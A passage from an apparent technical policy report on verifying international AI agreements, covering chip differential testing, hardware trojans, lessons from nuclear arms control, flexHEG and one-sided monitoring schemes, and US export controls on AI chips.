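A formal proof can cover all inputs. The proof software treats the inputs as unknowns and either proves that the circuit description always matches the specification or finds a case where it doesn't. Huang and colleagues found their bug in the Rocket processor core this way, and Intel used formal proof much more for arithmetic circuits after the Pentium fault. The method works well for a single adder or multiplier. A whole processor has far too many possible states, so engineers usually prove parts of it correct, or prove that it behaves correctly for a limited number of clock cycles. The proof also applies only to the circuit description, so it doesn't show that the finished chip matches.

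### Comparing chips from several makers

In differential testing, a tester runs the same instructions on several chips and investigates every difference in the results. The tester doesn't need a description of the circuits, but the chips must share an instruction set, because otherwise there would be no reason to expect the same results.

Fabian Thomas, Michael Schwarz and their colleagues at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, applied the method to RISC-V processors in 2024 with a tool called RISCVuzz. Their 2025 paper describes a later version, RISCover, which they used on eight processors from three makers: T-Head (a subsidiary of Alibaba), SiFive and SpacemiT. It works as follows:

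1. A server generates a random sequence of typically three to five instructions, along with starting values for the registers. It favours instructions that rarely occur in a collection of 84,164 Debian Linux packages, since designers are less likely to have tested them thoroughly.
2. Each processor runs the sequence as an ordinary program without special privileges, and returns any registers and memory that changed.
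3. The server compares the results and treats any departure from the majority as suspicious.
4. It saves the sequence as a small program that a person can rerun and examine.

The most serious flaw RISCover found is GhostWrite, in T-Head's C910 and C920. Processors normally give each program its own virtual addresses and translate them into physical locations in memory, so that one program cannot overwrite another's data. A faulty vector instruction on these two chips skips the translation and writes a byte directly to a physical location. Any user can exploit this to take complete control of the machine. In one logged test, the C910 executed the instruction on an invalid address without an error, while T-Head's smaller C906 reported a memory error and three other processors rejected the instruction as illegal. RISCover finds the flaw in less than a second.

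CISPA reports that the team told T-Head about the flaw in February 2024, and that the only remedy was to disable the vector extension. Linux has done this on affected chips since version 6.14. Intel and AMD can often correct a faulty instruction by updating the processor's microcode, the internal software that controls how it carries out instructions, but these RISC-V chips cannot be updated this way. On the C910, disabling the extension slows memory copying by up to 33%. An AI program would slow down much more, because it depends on vector instructions.

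The team also found sequences that halt three other processors, the C906, the C908 and SpacemiT's X60. The flaw in the C906 has no remedy because T-Head's extension on that chip cannot be switched off. On a board with SiFive's U54, storing a zero at certain addresses sometimes wrote −1 instead. The fault was in the firmware, the low-level software that comes with the board, and a later version fixed it.

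GhostWrite also shows why testing a published design is a poor substitute for testing the chip. Thomas and colleagues ran Cascade, a leading tool for testing processor designs in simulation, on the C910 and C906 source code for 14 days on 64 processor cores. Cascade could not have found GhostWrite, because the C910 code that T-Head released does not include the vector extension. In simulation, Cascade also tested only 26 instructions a second on the C910 design, while RISCover tested up to 59,205 a second on a real C908.

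Differential testing cannot detect an error that all the chips share, and Thomas and colleagues note that it becomes less effective when only one maker supports an instruction. They excluded most control registers, as well as instructions whose results vary from run to run. A designer who has no second chip can use a reference model instead. *GoldenFuzz*, a testing tool for RISC-V designs, uses a language model to generate blocks of instructions and compares the design's results with the reference model's.

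RISCover's method of comparing chips from different makers can't yet be used on the matrix units of AI accelerators, because no two makers implement the same matrix instruction and their rounding differs even when the chips work as intended. If several makers adopted one exactly defined matrix instruction, testers could compare their chips within minutes of receiving them.

### Looking for hidden functions

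It is much harder to support the claim that a chip has no other functions, because the tester doesn't know what to look for. One place to look is among the instruction codes with no documented meaning, which make up about 14.5% of RISC-V's four-byte codes. RISCover tries these too. SiFive's P550 executed almost 42 million codes that it should have rejected. They seem to duplicate ordinary instructions, which suggests a carelessly designed decoder rather than a concealed feature.

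Someone who wanted to hide a function in a chip would make it respond only to a secret value. If a chip misbehaved only when a register contained one particular 64-bit number, random testing at 59,205 tests a second would take about ten million years on average to hit that number. GhostWrite was an accidental fault, and it was quick to find because eight of the 1,283 instructions in the test had it and none of them needed a special value to trigger it.

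A hardware trojan is a hidden function or weakness that someone deliberately builds into a chip. The obvious way to look for one is to remove the chip's layers, photograph them under an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout. In 2013 Georg Becker, Francesco Regazzoni, Christof Paar and Wayne Burleson showed that a trojan need not change the wires or transistor shapes that this comparison examines. They changed only the dopants, the impurities that give regions of silicon their electrical properties, so that some transistors no longer worked as designed. In their main example, a random-number generator became predictable to the attacker while its output still passed standard statistical tests. They demonstrated this on designs and did not claim to have found such a trojan in a commercial product.

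An inspector who knows about dopant trojans can look for them with an electron microscope, but has to prepare the chip specifically for this and destroys it in the process. In 2014 Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues removed a chip's upper layers down to the contacts, the vertical connections to the transistors, and found that differently doped regions differed in brightness under an electron microscope. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore goes too far when it calls such trojans nearly impossible to detect even with electron microscopy.

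The best evidence on ordinary layout changes comes from a 2023 experiment by Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium. They photographed four chips made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. One team made 40 small changes to the design files, rather than to the chips themselves, and a second team looked for mismatches between the files and the images. The second team found 37, and all three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip. Current AI chips use 3- to 5-nanometre processes and have many more transistors. The second team also had the layout for comparison, which a chip's buyer normally lacks.

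An inspection like this is most useful to a government that controls the design and wants to check its foundry. It helps much less against a designer who included the hidden function deliberately, because the circuit would then appear in both the layout and the silicon.

### Trusted electronics in nuclear arms control

Nuclear inspectors have tried since the late 1980s to build electronics that two rival states could both trust. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real warhead, while its owner, the host, wants to keep the design secret. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the object's radiation but displays only "pass" or "fail". The host must be sure that the device does not leak the measurement, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch that makes it display "pass" for a fake.

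Prototype systems for verifying nuclear warheads could make the necessary measurements, but Yan and Glaser call hidden "trapdoors" and unknown side channels, through which secrets might leak, serious obstacles to adopting any of them. Their review, *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, reports that a system from Sandia National Laboratories reliably identified weapons and components in tests at Pantex, the US plant that assembles and dismantles warheads. US experts demonstrated another system to Russian officials in 2000, and a Russian-built one followed in 2009.

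Researchers also tried to make tampering harder by changing how they bought the parts. Yan and Glaser describe an American system from 2005 to 2008 whose builders used off-the-shelf components, blind buying and random selection. A supplier who does not know which parts will go into an inspection device has difficulty tampering with the right ones. These methods do not help if every copy of a part has the same weakness.

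Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, reviewed the field again and concluded that no viable, widely accepted system had emerged after almost thirty years. The host would have to let a device measure classified objects, and the inspector would have to be highly confident in the result, which might require examining the device afterwards. No device has met both conditions, and a host has good reason to refuse that examination because the device may still contain secret data. Kütt and Glaser attribute the failure to a lack of trust in the electronics that process the data. They add that most projects aimed for simplicity but used complicated hardware. One used five computers, and another ran a version of Windows XP.

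A prototype radiation inspection system uses an Apple IIe computer. In tests with small laboratory radiation sources, it distinguished slightly different objects in two to three minutes. The computer's 6502 processor is a 1970s design with 4,237 transistors. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, reconstructed its circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. Whoever made the processor around 1980 could hardly have planted a backdoor for inspection software that nobody had yet written. By contrast, Nvidia's Rubin has about 79 million times as many transistors, and its makers know what customers will use it for.

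*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* (Philippe and d'Errico, 2020) proposes a sensor that does not rely on trusted electronics, partly because someone can manipulate hardware below the transistor level. That may work for counting neutrons, but there is no equivalent for running a language model.

No system has been accepted, partly because there was little demand for one. US-Russian treaties counted missiles, submarines and bombers, so inspectors never had to look inside a warhead, and Yan and Glaser write that most work on one of the two main approaches slowed after the late 1990s. If a treaty had depended on it, governments might have accepted a device that researchers considered imperfect. But the difficulty that Kütt and Glaser describe would be much greater for an AI accelerator, at least if both sides had to trust the same chip. They would not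 have to in schemes where each side relies only on its own hardware.

### Alteration after a check

Arms-control researchers have also studied how to tell whether someone has altered a device since its last inspection. New START, the US-Russian treaty that ran from 2011 to 2026, gave the host country many chances to alter inspectors' equipment. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days in advance. The host could partly disassemble it during an eight-hour examination, and it also stored the equipment between uses.

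Vavrek and colleagues propose that the inspector run the device on a secret list of random settings and record its responses. When the device comes back, the inspector repeats the tests and compares the results. They tried this on a gamma-ray detector after tampering with its software. In one attack, hidden code duplicated 10% of the detector's counts, but only during the hour of the planned inspection. This would let the host remove a tenth of the material from a warhead. The random settings included the computer's clock. If the inspector spreads the clock settings over a week, each one has a 1 in 168 chance of falling within that hour, so 500 tests would have about a 95% chance of triggering the hidden code at least once.

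The comparison is simpler for a chip running a deterministic program, because the program's output should be identical down to the last bit, whereas radiation counts fluctuate naturally. But the method cannot find anything that was already in the chip when the inspector made the first recording. It also misses changes that the tests do not trigger, such as one that makes the chip respond to a secret 64-bit number. Vavrek and colleagues write that authentication, their term for establishing that a device is genuine and unaltered, "remains an open problem in arms control".

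A chip's behavior can also change while its silicon stays the same. The firmware update that repaired the U54 board changed what its store instructions did, and a microcode update can change how instructions behave on an Intel or AMD processor. A check is therefore valid only for the firmware and microcode versions tested. To find out whether someone has swapped the chips, an inspector can take a random sample and image them, which destroys them. If 1% of the chips are counterfeit and imaging always identifies counterfeits, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one.

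### What counts as independently built

Comparing two chips provides strong evidence only if a fault in one is unlikely to occur in the other. Even chips from different companies can have the same fault if it comes from a layer they share.

| Shared layer | How both chips can get the same fault | What would make the chips more independent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Both teams correctly build something the specification got wrong | A separate review of the specification |
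| Reference model and tests | Both teams accept the same wrong answer as correct | A second model, written by other people |
| Licensed cores | Both chips contain the same circuit | Separately designed cores |
| Design software | The tool mistranslates both designs or adds the same circuit to them | Tools from different vendors |
| Foundry | Both chips use the same faulty cells, or the same insider alters both | Different foundries and cell libraries |
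| Compiler and libraries | Both chips correctly run the same wrong program | A second compiler and separately written libraries |

Two parties who want to compare results must share the specification, so the specification is the one layer they cannot make independent. Nvidia's Rubin and Huawei's Ascend probably already have little manufacturing in common, but design software is harder to separate because China still relies mostly on foreign tools.

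Compilers are easy to overlook because they are not part of the chip. Nvidia, AMD and Huawei all build compilers on LLVM, an open-source toolkit, so a mistake in LLVM could affect all three. In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained how a compiler could also be made to secretly insert a backdoor into the programs it translates and copy the trick into later versions of itself, leaving nothing suspicious in anyone's source code. Chip design software translates circuit descriptions in a broadly similar way.

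### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Even when two teams share only the specification, their mistakes may coincide. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, published the best-known experiment on this in 1986. Twenty-seven students each wrote a program separately to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

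Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests, given their individual failure rates. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

The students had trouble with the same parts of the problem, though they had not copied from one another. Several compared two angles by comparing their cosines, which is correct in exact mathematics but can give the wrong answer when the computer rounds the numbers.

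Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had described the reason mathematically a year earlier. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two teams who work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If programs failed independently, their joint failure rate would be only the first term, the square of the average failure rate. The second term, the variance of θ, is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a tenth of those, and none fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in a thousand. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on one input in a million, but the true rate is one in ten thousand.

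Algirdas Avižienis, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and the leading advocate of running several versions of a program side by side, argued with his colleagues' support that the experiment had not followed their rules for developing such versions and that its acceptance test was too weak. More careful development would probably have removed many of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in 1990 that they had tested only whether failures were independent, and had never claimed that several versions were useless. Their own data show that several versions can help, since a majority vote among three of their programs would have failed about 19 times less often than a single program on average.

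The objections cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence, because Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies to professional teams too. Chip designers test far more than the students did, and a reference model like RISC-V's removes many chances to misread the specification. But different chip designers still make the same mistakes. Thomas and colleagues found that three T-Head processors and SpacemiT's X60 all get stuck in the same way when they read from certain invalid addresses, and Spectre affected chips from Intel, AMD and Arm's licensees. So if two chips each give a wrong answer once in a billion operations, a verifier can't multiply the two rates and expect both to be wrong only once in 10¹⁸ operations.

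The students' programs gave yes-or-no answers, so two wrong answers to the same question were identical. Chips that return 32-bit numbers give the verifier an advantage, because two wrong answers pass a comparison only if they are the same number. Two unrelated faults will rarely produce that match, but a shared library or a mistake in the specification easily could.

Probabilities estimated from accidents don't apply to sabotage, because the attacker chooses when the chip fails. If one state hides a function in its own accelerators, a rival state has no reason to build a matching one, so any wrong result the function causes should show up when the rival repeats the computation on its own chips. That protection disappears if one attacker can tamper with both states' chips through a shared foundry, design tool or compiler.

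## Verification schemes for states that distrust each other's chips

No existing test would let an American inspector certify that a Chinese AI chip has no hidden functions, or the other way round. Researchers have proposed two ways to work with that limit. One is to fit every accelerator with a small processor that is simple and open enough for both states to trust. The most developed proposal for this kind of mutual trust is flexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee". The other is for each state to rely only on machines it made itself, and to accept a result only if the two states' machines agree. A 2026 working draft by Naci Cankaya, whose emulator of Nvidia's arithmetic appeared earlier, sets out a scheme for this one-sided trust.

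### A processor that both states trust

David "davidad" Dalrymple had the original idea for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), and ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned the main reports on it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions that pass in and out. It also holds a secret key, which it uses to sign statements about the chip's work so that outsiders can check them.

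Suppose a treaty limits training to 10²⁶ operations per model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations behind every intermediate result and attaches a signed receipt. When results from three chips are combined, the next processor adds their counts. At the end of training, the last processor can sign the statement "fewer than 10²⁶ operations" without revealing the exact total, the training data or the model's design. To show that it trained no larger model, an operator has to produce receipts for all its work and show that they account for its data centre's full capacity. Petrie and colleagues admit that a cheater might hide extra computation in files that look like training data, though they expect a solution.

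Both states would need to be able to audit the guarantee processor, so its design would be open source. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest comparing the published design with scans of randomly chosen processors. Another option is to use FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after manufacture, because their regular structure may make physical changes easier to spot. A third is to buy three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, run the same instructions on all of them and accept the majority result. The three would need a common instruction set, but only for a small general-purpose processor, and RISC-V already provides one. Petrie and Aarne write that each Nvidia GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small RISC-V cores for tasks such as chip management, but Nvidia does not publish the designs.

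The accelerator can stay a black box if all its traffic passes through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne would still like the guarantee processor to repeat some of the accelerator's calculations. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU has 192 streaming multiprocessors, so double-checking one of them would take roughly 1/192 of the GPU's computing power. The guarantee processor would then need either an exact description of how the GPU rounds or a tolerance for differences in the results, as a verifier does when it repeats a computation elsewhere.

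*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), explains how states would control the rules. The processor accepts new firmware only if k of n authorised parties have signed it, such as four of six governments. It could also stop the accelerator if the owner fails to install an update every three months or so. This would give the signatories a lot of power over the owner, so the report suggests that a chip could always go back to a permanent minimum rule, such as a limit on how many chips can work together.

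The enclosure stops an owner from bypassing the guarantee processor. Its walls could contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts or drills it. When this happens, the enclosure wipes the secret keys, and it could also destroy the accelerator by triggering thousands of tiny one-way switches in the accelerator's circuits. A seal that shows signs of tampering is enough if the states only want to verify past work, but if the rules have to hold in the future, the enclosure must disable the accelerator before the owner can remove the guarantee processor.

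### The case for flexHEG, and what is missing

The best argument for flexHEG is that it can prevent a violation as well as detect one. Detection does little against a terrorist group that does not fear punishment or a state that is too powerful to punish. A flexHEG chip could block a forbidden training job. It could also make new kinds of agreement possible. For example, one state could run another state's model privately on its own flexHEG hardware without being able to copy the model or remove its safeguards, which is an assurance that no inspection scheme offers the model's developer.

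A flexHEG agreement would also be harder to leave, because existing chips would keep enforcing the rules after relations broke down. But this protection weakens over time, since a state with its own chip factories could start making accelerators without guarantee processors.

Petrie and colleagues use a simple game-theoretic model to argue that an agreement could be stable even without enforcement if early detection keeps a defector's chance of winning an AI race to 75% or less, both sides see at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without coordination, and neither thinks winning would be 1.5 times as good as keeping the agreement. A rough calculation gives about the same threshold. If the agreement is worth 1 and both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, defection is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01. The argument supports any scheme that detects cheating quickly, not flexHEG in particular.

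The enclosure is probably the weakest part of the proposal. The interim report said it was unclear whether states could break the best existing enclosures, but by 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could. The cost of breaking into each device is unknown, and it matters because a cheater would have to open thousands of enclosures to assemble a large training cluster. Existing enclosures protect small security chips, whereas an AI accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which must escape through the enclosure's walls.

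Much of the remaining work is in software and circuit design. Petrie and colleagues call for an open guarantee processor, perhaps based on open security designs such as OpenTitan, and for protocols that turn detailed logs into simple claims. Developers also need ways to make accelerators already in use tamper-evident. Encrypting traffic between GPUs is a smaller problem. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an Nvidia H100 sends over its fast links to other GPUs would take about 3% of its computing power.

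Dalrymple originally hoped that chips could enforce the rules without reporting anything to anyone, so that no authority would need to know where the chips were. Petrie and colleagues now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip that searches software for security flaws does the same work whether its owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. States would also want to inspect such a new device from time to time, which would require a register of owners and locations. FlexHEG could help keep the register accurate by checking a chip's approximate location. Bills in Congress would require exported chips to have this function.

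Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development. Changing the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and the previous generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to become obsolete. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, the transition would finish between late 2030 and late 2034, well after Petrie and Aarne's target of large-scale deployment by 2027.

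Retrofitting would be faster. The most promising place for the guarantee processor is the network interface controller, which connects a server to the wider network, because data-centre owners can already replace it with another company's version. The interim report also describes work on a prototype made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of which goes on the AI processor. The prototype was not meant to meet the full security requirements.

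### A separate machine for each state

Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, he recommends that researchers give much lower priority to processors that two rival states can both trust, because decades of similar attempts in nuclear arms control have failed and inspectors may not find hardware trojans. In his scheme, both states need to trust only optical components, cables and enclosures, which contain no digital logic.

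Suppose that China wants to check an American data centre. The scheme would work as follows:

1. A customer's request enters a group of accelerators through an optical fibre, and the answer leaves the same way. An optical splitter copies the light to a monitoring device that China trusts. The simplest splitter is a pair of glass fibres fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope.
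2. The device computes hashes of groups of network packets without interpreting their contents. It sends out no timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message.
3. The hashes pass through an American gateway that turns the light into an electrical signal and back again. This removes any message hidden in the light itself, and the gateway can also vary the timing. Another splitter returns a copy to the Chinese device, which checks that the gateway changed nothing.
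4. The American operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the Chinese device sent out nothing else. It keeps the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of what each part of it contained.
5. Later, China picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed checking system inside the American site. The operator enters the matching traffic, along with the software versions, batch sizes and other details needed to repeat the computation.
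6. At least three machines receive identical copies. The United States trusts one, China another and a third party the last. Each checks the traffic against the hashes, repeats the computation and judges whether it followed the rules.
7. The machines compare their verdicts. If they agree, a short result goes to both governments. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

If the operator cannot produce traffic that matches a chosen hash, it fails the check. The system can also leak a little information, because a malicious machine could disagree on purpose and China would learn one bit from the missing result. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many such faults they will tolerate.

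### A small trusted machine and a fast untrusted one

A machine simple enough for its owner to verify completely is far too slow to run a large AI model. Cankaya therefore gives each side two machines. The small one, which he calls the instructor, holds the prover's claimed result and makes the final comparison. The fast one, the executor, can be an ordinary AI accelerator that nobody trusts. The instructor sends the executor the inputs but not the claimed result, because the executor could otherwise return that result without doing the calculation.

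Some evidence suggests that the checking device can be very small. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a Princeton project in which a separate device checks an untrusted processor's results before they leave the computer. The prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware description code, but it checked an ordinary processor, not an AI accelerator.

Withholding the claimed result from the executor may not be enough, because the prover supplies the inputs. If the executor comes from the prover's country and contains a hidden function, the prover could put a coded message in a long prompt, specifying the false result to return. The verifier can avoid this by using a chip that the prover had no part in making. But that chip will probably round differently, so the verifier must either emulate the prover's arithmetic or have an accelerator built to the same specification.

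### What the draft leaves unsolved

Cankaya's scheme relies less on chips than on guards, walls and cables. He assumes that the accelerators can communicate with the outside only through the monitored fibre, so someone must watch who enters the building and what they touch, and sensors must be able to detect radio and sound signals. He considers it enough to keep hidden communication around the main servers below kilobits per second. The sealed checking system needs much stricter protection because China's programmable machines handle American model weights and customer data inside it, and even a few leaked bits could matter.

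The monitored fibre also does not show what the accelerators send one another. For inference, a monitored group can be as small as a few hundred accelerators. Training would need a much larger group or splitters on the faster internal links. To stop an operator from keeping an undeclared model in memory, Cankaya suggests filling the memory with random data and then asking for random pieces of it. A machine that still holds the data can answer from its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one to two microseconds. He knows of no experiment that has measured this difference from a probe on a data-centre network.

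The proposal is a working draft, published to invite criticism, and nobody has built the full system. Cankaya calls his account of possible attacks under-developed. He also leaves open how to install and power the monitoring devices securely, and where the verifier's own equipment would go.

Pilot work has begun on some of the parts. Besides testing network monitoring on a rack of H200s, Amodo has run early experiments on wiping memory and is studying whether optical splitters work reliably at the speeds of modern data-centre links. Researchers at Rice University built a device that removes hidden messages from packet headers and timing, but it uses a reprogrammable switch. A treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, which are harder to tamper with, and nobody has built one yet. These projects test individual parts, so they are weak evidence that the whole system would withstand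 a hostile state.

### Six ways to verify an agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research institute RAND, compares six approaches to verification. It draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and covers only AI work that uses thousands of chips for several months.

| Approach | Evidence it provides | Main weakness |
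|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip's own record of its work | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware beside the chip |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and similar measurements | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs a separate trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
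| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | People may lie without detection |
| National intelligence | Human, cyber and signals intelligence | Third parties find it hard to check |

Baker and colleagues list flexHEG under network taps, although a guarantee processor built into the accelerator would fit just as well under security features. Cankaya's scheme also relies mainly on network taps. His replay of sampled work resembles the checks that Baker and colleagues pair with analogue sensors. In those checks, a trusted cluster repeats part of the declared work, and power readings show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing.

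Neither flexHEG nor Cankaya's scheme can find a secret data centre full of unmonitored chips. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies might, because a large data centre needs builders, engineers and suppliers who could reveal it. These approaches also require little new technology, so states could use them first. But their effectiveness is hard to predict, and a government willing to punish informants can make whistleblowing much rarer.

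Baker and colleagues describe the six approaches as largely independent, and argue that a complete version of any one could verify an agreement by itself. Network taps and analogue sensors may be less independent than this, because both are likely to rely on a trusted cluster to analyse the evidence, and a state that compromised the cluster might defeat both. Baker and colleagues also expect that states could get round the technical approaches until research on them has advanced substantially.

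### Comparing mutual and one-sided trust

| | FlexHEG built into new chips | FlexHEG added to existing chips | Cankaya's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What both states must inspect | Guarantee processor, firmware, enclosure and their supply chains | The same, plus the connection to the accelerator | Splitters, one-way links, cables and enclosures |
| Time to deploy | 3.7–7.9 years from when chipmakers start | Shorter; the target was 2027 | Weeks or months, as a goal |
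| Works with existing accelerators | No | Yes, in principle | Yes, in principle |
| Can block forbidden work | Yes | Yes, if the enclosure holds | No |
| Needs a common specification for | The guarantee processor | The guarantee processor | Hashes and file formats; exact arithmetic for replay |

The deployment times are not equally reliable. Petrie and Aarne based theirs partly on how quickly Nvidia's past chip generations replaced one another. Cankaya set "weeks or months" as a requirement for the design, along with a cost below 10% of that of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%. Even if factories could supply the splitters quickly, rival governments would still have to agree on guards, inspections and access to each other's data centres.

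Cankaya's approach looks more practical for discouraging secret violations within the next few years because it avoids the hardest problem, proving to both sides that a chip is safe. States that want rules to hold even after one of them openly breaks the agreement need something like flexHEG. They could also start with outside monitoring and add guarantee processors to later generations of chips.

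### Where one-sided trust needs a common specification

Even without a chip that both trust, the two states have to agree on some technical definitions. The simplest is the hash function. The American operator must get the same hashes as the Chinese device, or an accurate record will look false. Published standards such as SHA-3 already define every bit of the output, and the calculation involves no rounding, so any two correctly working chips will produce the same hash from the same data. The states would still have to decide how many packets to include in each hash.

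These schemes also need common file formats. Public standards already cover network packets and most ordinary files, but the manifest and the final verdict would need new ones. The verdict format should leave no spare space where a machine could hide a message. The rules for reading files must be unambiguous, because two uncompromised machines that read the same file differently could reach different verdicts and block the result.

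The small trusted machines in Cankaya's scheme do not need a common instruction set, because they only have to apply the same rules to the same data. He wants them to come from different supply chains and to share as little code and architecture as possible, so that one flaw does not affect them all. The states could agree on the source code for new checking programs, and each could then compile it for its own processor.

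A specification for AI chips matters most for the replayed arithmetic. Cankaya does not require identical hardware, because an emulator can reproduce the prover's rounding. But with a common instruction-level specification, China could use its own accelerators as executors instead of a slow emulator or American chips that might contain a hidden function.

Similar differences could affect the judgement of whether a computation followed the rules. Cankaya expects that AI models might do some of this screening, for example by deciding whether an output is part of a banned cyberattack. If the two sides' accelerators round differently, the same model could occasionally classify a borderline output differently on each. The states could avoid this problem by choosing a model that runs entirely in integer arithmetic, since the screening does not have to reproduce the behaviour of the prover's chip.

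## Export controls on finished AI chips and remote computing

Verification schemes like these need accelerators on both sides, and US law restricts who can get them. The restrictions cover most leading AI chips, including those made in foreign factories. They also limit the simplest way to check a computation, which is to repeat it on the same model of chip. Even a single server of Nvidia H100s could lawfully go to a Chinese verifier only under a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences and writes the rules that govern them, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

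### How US law reaches a chip made abroad

A chip needs a licence only if it is "subject to the EAR" and the transaction triggers a licence requirement. Almost everything in the United States or of US origin is subject to the EAR. The de minimis rule and the foreign direct product rule extend the regulations to goods made elsewhere.

| Concept | Meaning | How it can catch a chip made in Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
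| Control list | A catalogue of items by type; category 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 the computers that contain them | The chip's performance puts it in 3A090, wherever the factory is |
| Technology | Information for developing, producing or using an item, which counts as an item itself | Sending the layout from California to the foundry is an export |
| Destination | The country where the item is going | A shipment from Taiwan to China needs a licence |
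| End user | The company or person who will have it | A sale to a Chinese company's office in Singapore needs a licence |
| End use | What the recipient will do with it | A shipment to a German data centre needs a licence if the centre rents enough computing to Chinese companies |
| De minimis rule | A foreign product is subject to the EAR if controlled US-origin parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25% | A package assembled in Taiwan qualifies if US-made dies account for 30% of its value |
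| Foreign direct product rule | A foreign product is subject to the EAR if it results from specified US technology, software or equipment | The designer used US design software, or the foundry used US machines |

The foreign direct product rule matters most for AI chips, because most of them come from Taiwan and may contain few US-made parts. Nearly every advanced chip depends on design software from Synopsys or Cadence and on machines from US makers such as Applied Materials. The rule can therefore apply even if the designer, the foundry and the buyer are all outside the United States. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the version for advanced computing chips still applies to every destination. National Law Review (2026) adds that a chip covered by the rule stays subject to the EAR after a foreign company builds it into a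 foreign board or server.

BIS has applied the same reasoning to Chinese chips, warning in May 2025 that Huawei had probably developed or produced its Ascend accelerators in breach of US rules and that anyone who used them without authorisation risked a penalty. The warning matters to companies that do business in the United States, but much less to a Chinese data centre that buys chips from a Chinese foundry's customers and sells only in China.

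### Total processing performance and performance density

Category 3A090 depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines as

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation).

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition, so the factor of two counts both operations. The maker uses the number format that gives the highest result and counts only dense arithmetic, excluding the speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. The H100 performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). Its 8-bit rate is twice as high, but each operation counts half as much, so the TPP is the same.

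Performance density is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the processor dies, counting only dies made with the three-dimensional transistors used in newer processes. The H100 has a die of 814 square millimetres and a performance density of about 19. This measure stops a buyer from avoiding the TPP limit by combining many small but equally advanced chips.

BIS set the thresholds for processors in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

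| Category | A chip falls into it with |
|---|---|
| 3A090.a | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and performance density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 and performance density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Neither category covers chips below 4,800 TPP that were not designed or marketed for data centres. A third category, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory.

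TPP measures only arithmetic speed. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with a TPP of about 2,370 and a performance density of about 2.9, just below the limits, but gave it faster memory than the H100 has. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a finished language model, so the H20 was much better at running these models than would be expected from its TPP.

### The rules from October 2022 to November 2026

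The first AI chip rule, in October 2022, applied to a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links but kept the arithmetic units of the A100 and H100. BIS dropped the link-speed test a year later. Nvidia then produced the H20, and in 2025 the government required a licence to export that chip too.

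| Date | Measure | Effect on finished AI chips |
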